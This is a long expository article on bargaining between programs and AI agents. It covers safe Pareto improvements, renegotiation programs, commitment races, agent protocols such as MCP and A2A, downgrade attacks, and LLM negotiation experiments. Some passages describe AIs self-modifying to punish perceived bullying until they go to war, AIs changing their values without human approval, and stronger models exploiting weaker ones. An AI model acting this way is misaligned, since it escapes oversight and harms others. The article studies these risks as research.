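In other games, programs can create a lottery without a shared coin. If a player who withholds while the other shares got 10 instead of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, the players would do best by exploiting each other equally often, averaging 5 each, compared with 2 from mutual sharing. There are modal agents X₁, X₂, Y₁ and Y₂ such that X₁ exploits Y₁, X₂ exploits Y₂, Y₁ exploits X₂ and Y₂ exploits X₁. If player 1 picks between the X programs by coin toss and player 2 does the same with the Y programs, each has an even chance of getting the 10, much as in a jointly controlled lottery.

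This isn't an equilibrium, because player 2 could submit a program that always withholds and exploit both of player 1's programs. More complicated programs can check for such opponents, and an equilibrium with an average of 5 each exists, but it requires the players to spread their choices over programs with no limit on their rank. A program's rank is the number of layers of simpler programs it relies on. If a player's programs had a highest rank, the other player could write one that recognised a program of that rank and withheld from it, while treating the rest almost exactly as before.

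## Renegotiation programs and safe Pareto improvements

Programs that look for the same deals in different orders can both get a payoff of 0, even though each would have accepted either deal. Agents could replace such failures with an outcome that is better for both. But if failure is less bad, they may also bargain harder, and one of them could end up worse off than before. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by changing how agents bargain in a way that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would have done before.

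### Replacing a war with a lottery

DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10 units, A would win the war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each side 3 units. A then expects 4 and B expects 0. If they draw lots for the territory with the same odds, A expects 7 and B expects 3, and neither has to change its mind about who deserves the territory.

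Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

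If both countries demand the desert, their armies fight. The countries could send only their leaders instead, and a clash would then be harmless, giving each country a payoff of 1. But a country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions would choose to arm.

The parliaments don't know whether their commissions would avoid a war, and they don't want to guess the odds. They can still tell both commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions then face a game with the same payoffs as before, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case the payoffs stay the same.

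The pretence is necessary because, if the commissions valued the clash at 1, each would do best to demand the desert whatever the other did. Both countries would then always get 1, and a country that would otherwise have won the desert unopposed would get one unit less.

Requiring safety also rules out some changes that would benefit both players on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the representatives may reach (4, 0) or (0, 4), although (3, 3) is also possible. If they reach each of the first two half the time, each player averages 2 and would gain on average from always getting (3, 3). But the player who would have got 4 would then lose 1, so the change isn't safe.

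Later work gives players more ways to build safe improvements. In a token game, representatives choose among meaningless labels, and the players decide beforehand what each combination of labels pays. In an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an outcome worth v in the original dispute is worth 0.6v + 2 in the token game. The representatives rank the tokens as they ranked the original outcomes, with the same relative strength of preference, and every payoff below 5 goes up. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) also lets players pay each other or destroy some of the value. In its experiments on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements substantially larger and more common.

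### Choosing among safe improvements

In the war example, A might accept only a lottery with the war's odds, and B might accept only a fair coin. The lottery is worth 7 to A and 3 to B, and the coin is worth 5 to each. Both parties prefer either option to war, which is worth 4 to A and 0 to B, but if neither gives way, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem. The regress of stakes recurs here, with 2 units in dispute.

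They suggest that a player can accept whichever safe improvement the other demands. In many disputes every such improvement removes the war, so even a player who always defers gains something. But deferring lets the other side choose the division, and if both players defer, they need a further rule. In symmetric games, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect players to settle on a symmetric improvement, but the two firms in the running example aren't in symmetric positions.

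### A mismatch between sensible programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players jointly choose their instructions without estimating how the game would otherwise go. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' Scheduling Game, each player instead submits a program based on its own beliefs. The two AI assistants meet only if they pick the same slot, and otherwise both players get 0:

| Slot that both assistants pick | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
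| --- | --- | --- |
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 might expect player 2 to submit a yielding program, which picks Slot 1 if the other program is "always Slot 1" and otherwise picks Slot 2. This is sensible because it tries for player 2's favourite slot but avoids a clash with a stubborn opponent. "Always Slot 1" gives player 1 a payoff of 3 against the yielding program and 0 against "always Slot 2", while conceding gives 1 against either. Player 1 therefore does best with "always Slot 1" if it thinks the chance of facing the yielding program is above 1/3. If player 2 reasons in the same way, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens.

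### How a renegotiation program works

A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the player would have submitted anyway. It also contains a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome either the same outcome or one that is at least as good for both players and different from it. Algorithm 1 in the paper then works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
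2. If it is, work out the outcome that the two default programs would produce against each other.
3. Apply both renegotiation functions to that outcome and compare the results.
4. If the results are the same, play your part in that result.
5. If they differ, play your part in the default outcome.
6. If the other program isn't a renegotiation program, run your default program against it.

Suppose both assistants' default programs are stubborn, and both renegotiation functions replace any mismatch with a meeting in Slot 3. The defaults would clash, so the assistants meet in Slot 3 and each gets 1 instead of 0. If the defaults would have matched, nothing changes. Players therefore make a safe Pareto improvement when they add the same renegotiation function to their programs, whatever those programs are.

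A player might still refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond by comparing a program with its renegotiating version. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different outcome, the default programs' result stands and the player gets what it would have got without renegotiating. If the proposals match, the player gets at least that much. A player who renegotiates whenever it has nothing to lose will therefore always renegotiate.

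This argument assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation. A program that doesn't renegotiate with yours must treat your renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated your default. According to the paper, it is implausible that players would do otherwise, all else equal. But a program that compares texts can punish renegotiation by accident. The yielding program gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". If player 1 puts that text inside a renegotiation program, the texts no longer match, so the yielding program picks Slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. Taken literally, the assumption excludes the yielding program, which is what made stubbornness attractive, unless its designer rewrites it to look at the default inside the other program.

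### The Pareto meet minimum

Algorithm 1 helps only if both players choose the same improvement. In the running example, suppose the firms' default programs claim 8 and 6, which gives (0, 0). If firm 1's function replaces (0, 0) with (8, 4) and firm 2's replaces it with (6, 6), the firms still get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default. If the sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. For instance, firm 1 might accept anything that gives firm 2 at most 4, and firm 2 anything that gives firm 1 at most 6. The best outcome in the overlap is then (6, 4), as under Armstrong's rule.

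The sets may not overlap at all, so the paper looks for outcomes that every player has reason to include. The Pareto meet minimum gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is (1, 1) in the Scheduling Game and (6, 0) in the running example. This is the same as Rabin's guarantee for long talks, except that here the players' beliefs about each other may be wrong.

Firm 2's favourite outcome is (6, 6), so letting firm 1 have 6 doesn't reduce what firm 2 could hope to win. Firm 1's favourite outcome is (12, 0), so it gives up nothing by letting firm 2 have 0. If their default programs lead to (0, 0) and they have found no other agreement, firm 1 can add every outcome from (6, 0) to (12, 0) to its set, and firm 2 can add every outcome from (6, 0) to (6, 6). The only outcome they both add is (6, 0).

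Firm 1 has a reason not to add anything more generous. If it also accepted (6, 6), firm 2 could refuse everything else, and firm 1 would lose its chance of getting 8.

A program must also adapt its set to the other program. Suppose the sets in the Scheduling Game already overlap, and the programs would settle on (2, 0.8). If player 1's program adds (1, 1) without checking the other program's set, the selection function may pick (1, 1), since neither outcome is better for both players. Player 1 would then get 1 rather than 2. A program that reads the other's set first can add the outcomes from (2, 1) to (3, 1), none of which is worse for either player than (2, 0.8).

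The theorem needs two conditions. When the players add outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the one the selection function would have picked, the function must never leave a player worse off. Each player must also be certain that the other won't respond to these additions by accepting less. A player then never loses by adding such outcomes, and if both players add them, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum.

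### Why the guarantee stops there

The other 6 units in the running example are much harder to secure. Suppose firm 1 believes that firm 2 will accept any deal in which firm 1 gets up to 11.9. Firm 1 then has no reason to accept deals that give firm 2 more than 0.1, because the selection function might pick one of them. Suppose also that firm 2 believes firm 1 will accept any deal in which firm 2 gets up to 5.9, so firm 2 accepts only deals that give firm 1 at most 6.1. The best deal both accept is (6.1, 0.1), which wastes 5.8 units.

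More rounds don't necessarily help. The firms could raise their limits by 0.01 in each of ten rounds, both gaining every time, and still finish at (6.1, 0.1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, there are beliefs that satisfy the paper's assumptions and leave the players arbitrarily close to the minimum. The result applies to bargaining problems in which no two players can both get their best payoff.

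The guarantee gives firm 2 nothing it didn't already have. Without the cap on firm 2's payoff, the Pareto meet minimum would be (0, 0), and guaranteeing that wouldn't help either firm. A guarantee is worth more when failing to agree is worse than giving in. If the price war and the lawsuit of the threat game would leave the firms with (−4, −5), a guarantee of (6, 0) is worth 10 units to firm 1 and 5 to firm 2. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton apply this to mutually assured destruction in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If each side would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, players who meet the paper's conditions avoid annihilation.

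### What the programs must already share

The programs must be able to read each other's code and recognise each other as renegotiation programs, which requires a shared template. The players must also know all the payoffs, submit their programs without seeing each other's, and use the same selection function. Unlike a shared list of deals in proof-based bargaining, the template doesn't fix the order in which the programs consider deals. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave it to future work to relax the standard assumptions about reading code and recognising templates.

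They argue that the players have nothing to bargain over when choosing a selection function. Suppose the firms' sets overlap on every split from (6, 6) to (8, 4). A function that favours firm 1 would pick (8, 4), while one that favours firm 2 would pick (6, 6). Under either function, though, the firms can reach whichever outcome they like by shrinking their sets to that single split. The firms would then care only about choosing the same function.

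This shows that the same outcomes are possible under every selection function, but the firms must also expect the same outcomes under each one. If firm 1 thinks firm 2 will forget to shrink its set, firm 1 prefers the function that favours it, and the firms again dispute 2 units. The paper says only that it is reasonable to assume equal expectations.

In a July 2024 summary, Macé and colleagues wrote that the result limits the losses from failed bargaining without requiring coordination, and that its assumptions about beliefs are mild. They toned down the forum version in July 2026, and it now describes those assumptions as arguably strong.

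One reason is an objection by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, described in the 2026 agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three did this work. If a player adds the fallback to its set against any renegotiation program, the other player has less to lose by being tough. In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 2 can settle for a fair coin flip between the first two slots, worth 2, or accept only Slot 2, worth 3 if player 1 gives way. If failure pays 0, holding out is better only if the chance that player 1 gives way is above 2/3. If failure pays the guaranteed 1, that chance only has to be above 1/2. Player 2 may therefore respond to the offer by accepting fewer outcomes, which the theorem assumes it won't do. The agenda suggests offering the fallback only to programs that don't respond this way, but says the details still need checking.

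### Commitment races

Programs that players submit at the same time can't influence each other's design. A player that can commit early may be able to force the other to adapt. For example, a firm that names its demand first can ask for nearly everything. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this creates a race to commit among agents who choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible commitments once they learn of them, so each wants to commit before learning what the other has done. Both can do this even if one commits earlier, because what matters is what each knows when it commits.

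In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts asking for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, and the other counts asking for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. If the two firms had made these commitments, firm 1 would object to firm 2's claim of 6, since the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives firm 2 only 4, and firm 2 would object to firm 1's claim of 8.

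Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents that foresee this problem could fall into it, because each gains by committing early, when it knows least, although all of them would gain by thinking first. He wasn't certain that the problem was a big one, but thought the stakes justified more work on it.

### The 2026 research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, published in April 2026, starts with a similar case. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until later. They could promise to back down if their demands turn out to clash, but each might fear that the other would exploit that promise by demanding more.

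The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might strictly prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when it had no one to consult. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent comes to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what the agent originally valued, which reduces the damage if a threat is carried out. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

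The agenda has three strands. The first would test whether current AI models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. The second would study how agents might lose the option of making these improvements, and would inform AI companies of the risk. The third would prepare AI systems to help with the research. The Center reports that, in its informal experience, models are still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

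It also asks which agents others will be willing to renegotiate with. An agent that expects renegotiation to limit its losses may demand more, as firm 1 might in the running example. Suppose firm 2 will claim either 6 or 4. Without renegotiation, firm 1 gets a sure 6 by claiming 6, so claiming 8 is better only if the chance that firm 2 claims 4 is above 3/4. If renegotiation guarantees firm 1 at least 6, it loses nothing by claiming 8. Firm 2's guarantee is 0, so its own risks don't change, and it may prefer that firm 1 not expect it to renegotiate.

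The Center considers two conditions that agents might impose. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires an agent to make the same demands whatever it expected about the other side's participation. A simple renegotiation program meets participation independence, because its default program makes the same demands either way. But a firm that wrote a tougher default because it expected to renegotiate would violate foreknowledge independence. The Center hasn't settled whether both conditions are necessary.

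### A model without equilibrium

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) drops several of the earlier paper's assumptions. The agents needn't maximise expected utility, commit at the same time or be able to read each other's source code, and they can make partial commitments before they settle on a complete program. For example, an agent might start by promising never to accept less than half, by handing its decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or by committing to a renegotiation procedure and leaving its demands for later.

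The model divides bargaining into two stages, before and after both agents know which program the other has committed to. In the first stage, each agent decides what to commit to, how long to think and how much to learn about the other's commitments. In the second, the programs make demands and either reach a deal or carry out their fallback plans.

An agent may even choose not to learn about another agent's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects it to influence her. Alice can show him that it won't by closing the channel through which she would learn of his commitment. Bob can close his channel for the same reason, and they may then commit to incompatible demands.

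The model still assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that reputation doesn't matter. It doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or share a bargaining solution. DiGiovanni hasn't yet worked out its main implications, so the model offers no replacement for the earlier guarantee when one agent commits first.

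## How AI agents negotiate protocols in practice

Renegotiation programs need a shared template to recognise each other. Systems that let AI agents choose their own protocols also start from something shared, but the agents usually choose only a communication protocol, which fixes the format and meaning of messages. A communication protocol settles less than a cooperation protocol, because two agents can agree on a format for price offers and still disagree about the price.

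### Agora

Large language models can talk to each other in ordinary language without preparation, but ordinary language is ambiguous, and running a model for every message takes a lot of computation. Fixed formats take little computation, but somebody has to write software for each one. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a meta-protocol that combines ordinary language with fixed formats.

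Agents describe a format in a plain-text protocol document, which contains everything another agent needs to use it. They refer to the document by its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text, so no central body has to number the documents. An exchange works as follows:

1. Agent A sends agent B the hash of a protocol document, a list of places to download it, and the message itself. If the hash field is empty, the message is in ordinary language.
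2. If B doesn't have the document, it downloads it and checks that the text produces the same hash.
3. If B can't or won't use the protocol, it replies "rejected".
4. Otherwise B answers, either by running a language model or by running a program that it has written for this protocol.

Agents that have never met can begin in ordinary language and write a protocol document if they expect to talk often. In one demonstration, a tour company's agent kept asking a weather agent for forecasts. The tour agent proposed what each message should contain, the weather agent wrote out the format, and the tour agent accepted it. Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents in model fees. Each exchange in ordinary language cost 2 cents, so the protocol paid for itself by the third use.

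In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 servers, such as requests to book a hotel room or order food. The agents ran on three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After three exchanges of the same type with a server, an assistant looked for an existing protocol, and after five it started negotiating a new one. A server asked for a negotiation after ten exchanges in ordinary language. The agents shared their protocol documents through three databases, so protocols written by one pair spread to others.

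The 1,000 requests cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language. Negotiation accounted for 6 per cent of the $7.67. Messages in ordinary language took 54 per cent, checking whether an existing protocol would work took 22 per cent, and writing programs took 17 per cent.

The agents sometimes developed similar protocols independently. When two agents had different defaults, the sender chose which one to use. Marro and colleagues adopted this rule for simplicity, and they also set the thresholds for when agents would negotiate. The agents wrote their own formats, but they never had to agree on how to choose one.

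### The Agent Network Protocol

*Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source project with a similar aim. Its bottom layer lets agents verify each other's identity and encrypt their messages. In the meta-protocol layer above, agent A describes in ordinary language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back, and proposes candidate protocols. Agent B can accept one, refuse because it can't do the task, or propose others. The agents continue until they agree or the negotiation fails. If they agree, each generates code for the protocol, and they test it together before using it. They renegotiate if their requirements change.

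Negotiating before every exchange would be slow and expensive, so agents can save the results and share them. The white paper leaves open how to give agents an economic incentive to upload their results and to select consensus protocols. An agent that pays for a negotiation benefits no more from the result than one that downloads it later, so each has a reason to wait for another to negotiate first. Each may also prefer that the consensus settle on a protocol it already has code for.

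Few systems let agents write protocols as they go. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine systems. Two support only one message format, five let agents choose from formats people defined in advance, and only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol let agents negotiate new formats while running. Sander and colleagues describe Agora as not ready for production and note that negotiation adds cost and delay.

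### Choosing a version

Most software negotiates only which version of a published protocol to use. For example, in Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts most web traffic, the client (the program that opens the connection) lists the versions it supports. The server picks one, or ends the connection with an error if it supports none of them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. Until July 2026, the two sides agreed on a protocol version in a handshake at the start of each connection. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a release that removed the handshake. Now every request names the version it uses, and a server that doesn't support that version must reply with an error listing the versions it does support. The Model Context Protocol specification tells the client to retry with a version both support, or to report an error to the user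 if there isn't one. A client can ask about the server's capabilities first, but it doesn't have to.

Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that connects agents to one another, and it is now part of the Linux Foundation, according to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*. Each agent publishes an Agent Card describing itself and listing the protocol versions it supports. The client names a version in every request, and the Agentic AI Foundation explains that a request without one counts as version 0.3, not the latest. An agent that supports only 1.0 returns an error to a client that uses 0.3.

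| System | What both sides must already share | Who offers | Who picks | If nothing matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLS | Format of the opening message | Client | Server | The connection ends |
| MCP, from July 2026 | Request format, with a field for the version | Client tries one version, and the server lists its own if it refuses | Client | The client reports an error |
| A2A 1.0 | Format of the card and request, and the default of 0.3 | Server | Client | The server returns an error |
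| Agora | Three-field message and ordinary language | Either side | Sender, but the receiver can refuse | The agents use ordinary language |
| Agent Network Protocol | Identity system and ordinary language | Both, in turn | Both must accept | The negotiation fails |

The agents in these systems don't negotiate their first step, because their developers follow the same published specification, or rely on models that have learned the same language, before the agents meet. This ends the regress in time in much the way Hume and Lewis proposed, except that the shared practice comes from a written standard instead of habit. The people who write and maintain that standard choose for everyone who adopts it.

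Changing the first step of a negotiation is awkward because the two sides can't negotiate a replacement for the message that opens it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed its first step in 2026, so older and newer clients and servers begin differently, and some software supports both methods. The MCP specification calls such software "dual-era".

### Downgrade attacks

In a downgrade attack, someone who controls the network between a client and a server gets them to use an old, weak version of an encryption protocol when both support a new, strong one. The attacker deletes the new version from the client's list of supported versions, or blocks every attempt to use it until the client tries the old one. Each side then acts as if the other supports nothing better, and the attacker can exploit the old version's weaknesses.

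The usual defence is to check the negotiation afterwards. At the end of a TLS handshake, each side sends a code calculated from all the messages in it. If the attacker changed any of them, the codes don't match and the connection ends. But in older versions the check depends on the outcome of the negotiation, because the two sides calculate the code with the methods they have just agreed on. An attacker who has pushed them towards weak enough methods may be able to forge it.

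TLS 1.3 adds a second safeguard. If a server that supports 1.3 negotiates an older version, it puts a fixed marker into a value that it normally signs. A client that also supports 1.3 detects the marker and ends the connection. Dropping the weak version is a simpler defence, but it cuts off anyone who has nothing newer.

Agent protocols have similar weak points. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes an automatic mode in which a client probes the server and falls back to the older method unless it recognises the reply as modern. An attacker who garbled the reply could force the fallback, though encryption makes this difficult. Developers can prevent the fallback by allowing only new versions. In A2A, an attacker could replace an agent's card with one that lists only an old version, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns against relying on unsigned cards.

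These defences protect two honest parties from a third party. A signature proves who wrote a list, but not that the list is complete, so a party can still omit a supported version it doesn't want to use.

### Compatibility and gains

An agent can bargain by leaving formats off the list it publishes. Suppose two Agora agents each pay 1 cent per exchange in ordinary language. Format X would save the sender 0.9 cents and the receiver 0.5, while format Y would save the sender 0.5 and the receiver 0.9. This is a battle of the sexes, and a sender that can choose picks X. But if the receiver publishes only Y and rejects X, the sender can either accept Y and save 0.5 cents or save nothing. If the sender refuses Y, the agents go back to ordinary language. They can still do business, but together they give up 1.4 cents of savings per exchange.

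A server can use the same tactic in MCP, because the specification lets it refuse a version that it could support. If the client tries version A and the server lists only B, the client does best to use B, provided that it supports B and doesn't expect the server to accept A after all. The server then gets its preferred outcome, much as the only speaker does in cheap talk.

Disputes over versions are usually mild, since both sides want to connect and often want the newest version they share. They mainly concern who does the work of changing. When an old A2A client meets a new agent, either the client can upgrade or the agent can support a second version. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends that the agent do so, and some server software, including ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.8.4*, already accepts both A2A 0.3 and 1.0. MCP's maintainers now keep deprecated features for at least twelve months,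 which splits the work between people who want to change and people who would rather not. These rules settle small conflicts over gains, but the maintainers made them, not the agents.

None of the five systems has a rule for dividing larger gains. The two firms in the running example could use the Agent Network Protocol to exchange proposals, with firm 1 offering (8, 4) and firm 2 countering with (6, 6). The negotiation could still fail even though every message would be valid. Rules for dividing the gains would have to come from another layer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a mechanism-design framework for agents that interact over A2A and MCP.

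Such rules would also need words that both agents understand the same way. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 agent protocols and found that most handle delivery and format well but offer little support for clarifying what a message means. A request to book a flight to Springfield can meet every formal requirement without showing which Springfield the sender means. An agreement to divide the gains fairly would likewise leave unclear what counts as fair.

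### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny and colleagues used four games to test what happens when separately trained agents have different ideas of fairness. A repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two games have several. They are a repeated battle of the sexes with unequal payoffs and a version of the Coin Game in which the most productive way to cooperate benefits one player more.

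In the first two games, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both had learned the same welfare function, and much worse if they had learned different ones. For example, suppose that both playing B gives payoffs of (4, 1) and both playing S gives (2, 2). An agent trained to maximise the total plays B, and one trained to avoid inequality plays S, so their choices don't match and both keep getting 0.

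One of the training methods made this harder to fix because it produces agents that cooperate according to a welfare function and punish partners who deviate. In the modified Coin Game, these agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to follow another fair rule for cheating and punished the partner.

Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent draws again at random from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that looks like real defection. They call such agents norm-adaptive. If two agents accept the same two functions and draw each with equal probability, they have a 50% chance of matching on each attempt. In the battle of the sexes experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

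But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts only one rule gets its way against one that accepts several, as with the programs that search for proofs. An agent can protect itself by drawing its favourite rule more often, but this reduces the chance of a match, as insisting does in Farrell's model. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off between robustness and exploitability fundamental.

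These results date from 2021 and come from agents that used small neural networks or lookup tables. The agents also had access to each other's payoffs, which companies' systems may lack.

### Language models that bargain

More recent experiments let language models negotiate directly, under rules the researchers chose. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or allocated a shared budget. The researchers varied how capable the models were, how much they could reason before answering, how strongly their interests conflicted and how many agents took part, up to ten.

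More capable models increased the total gains, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Zhang and colleagues found that play shifts from fair to exploitative as capability rises across current leading models. Differences in capability affected treaty bargaining less than the other two games, and extra reasoning didn't reliably improve an agent's results.

A stronger agent can therefore make the other side worse off even when the total payoff grows. Suppose two weak agents would reach (5, 5) in the running example, but the outcome becomes (7.5, 4) when firm 1 switches to a stronger model. The firms waste 0.5 units instead of 2, but firm 2 loses 1 unit. Firm 2 would have reason to object to the new model or to buy a stronger one itself.

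*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports experiments on supply chains in which some information was private and delay reduced the gains. The agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible gain, before subtracting losses from delay. But they took more than twice as many rounds as the study's benchmark, and the delay lost them 21 to 34 per cent of that largest gain. If the two firms lost the same share of their 12 units, they would lose 2.5 to 4.1 units, more than the 2 units that separate their preferred solutions.

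How the agents divided the gains depended partly on which company had made the model. When the two sides used models from different companies, the difference in company mattered as much as differences in capability between models from the same company. The study also notes that a firm can't change what delay costs it, but it can choose how patiently its agent bargains. A firm might win a larger share with an agent that acts as if delay costs the firm little. If both firms do this, they may just negotiate for longer and bear the cost of the delay.
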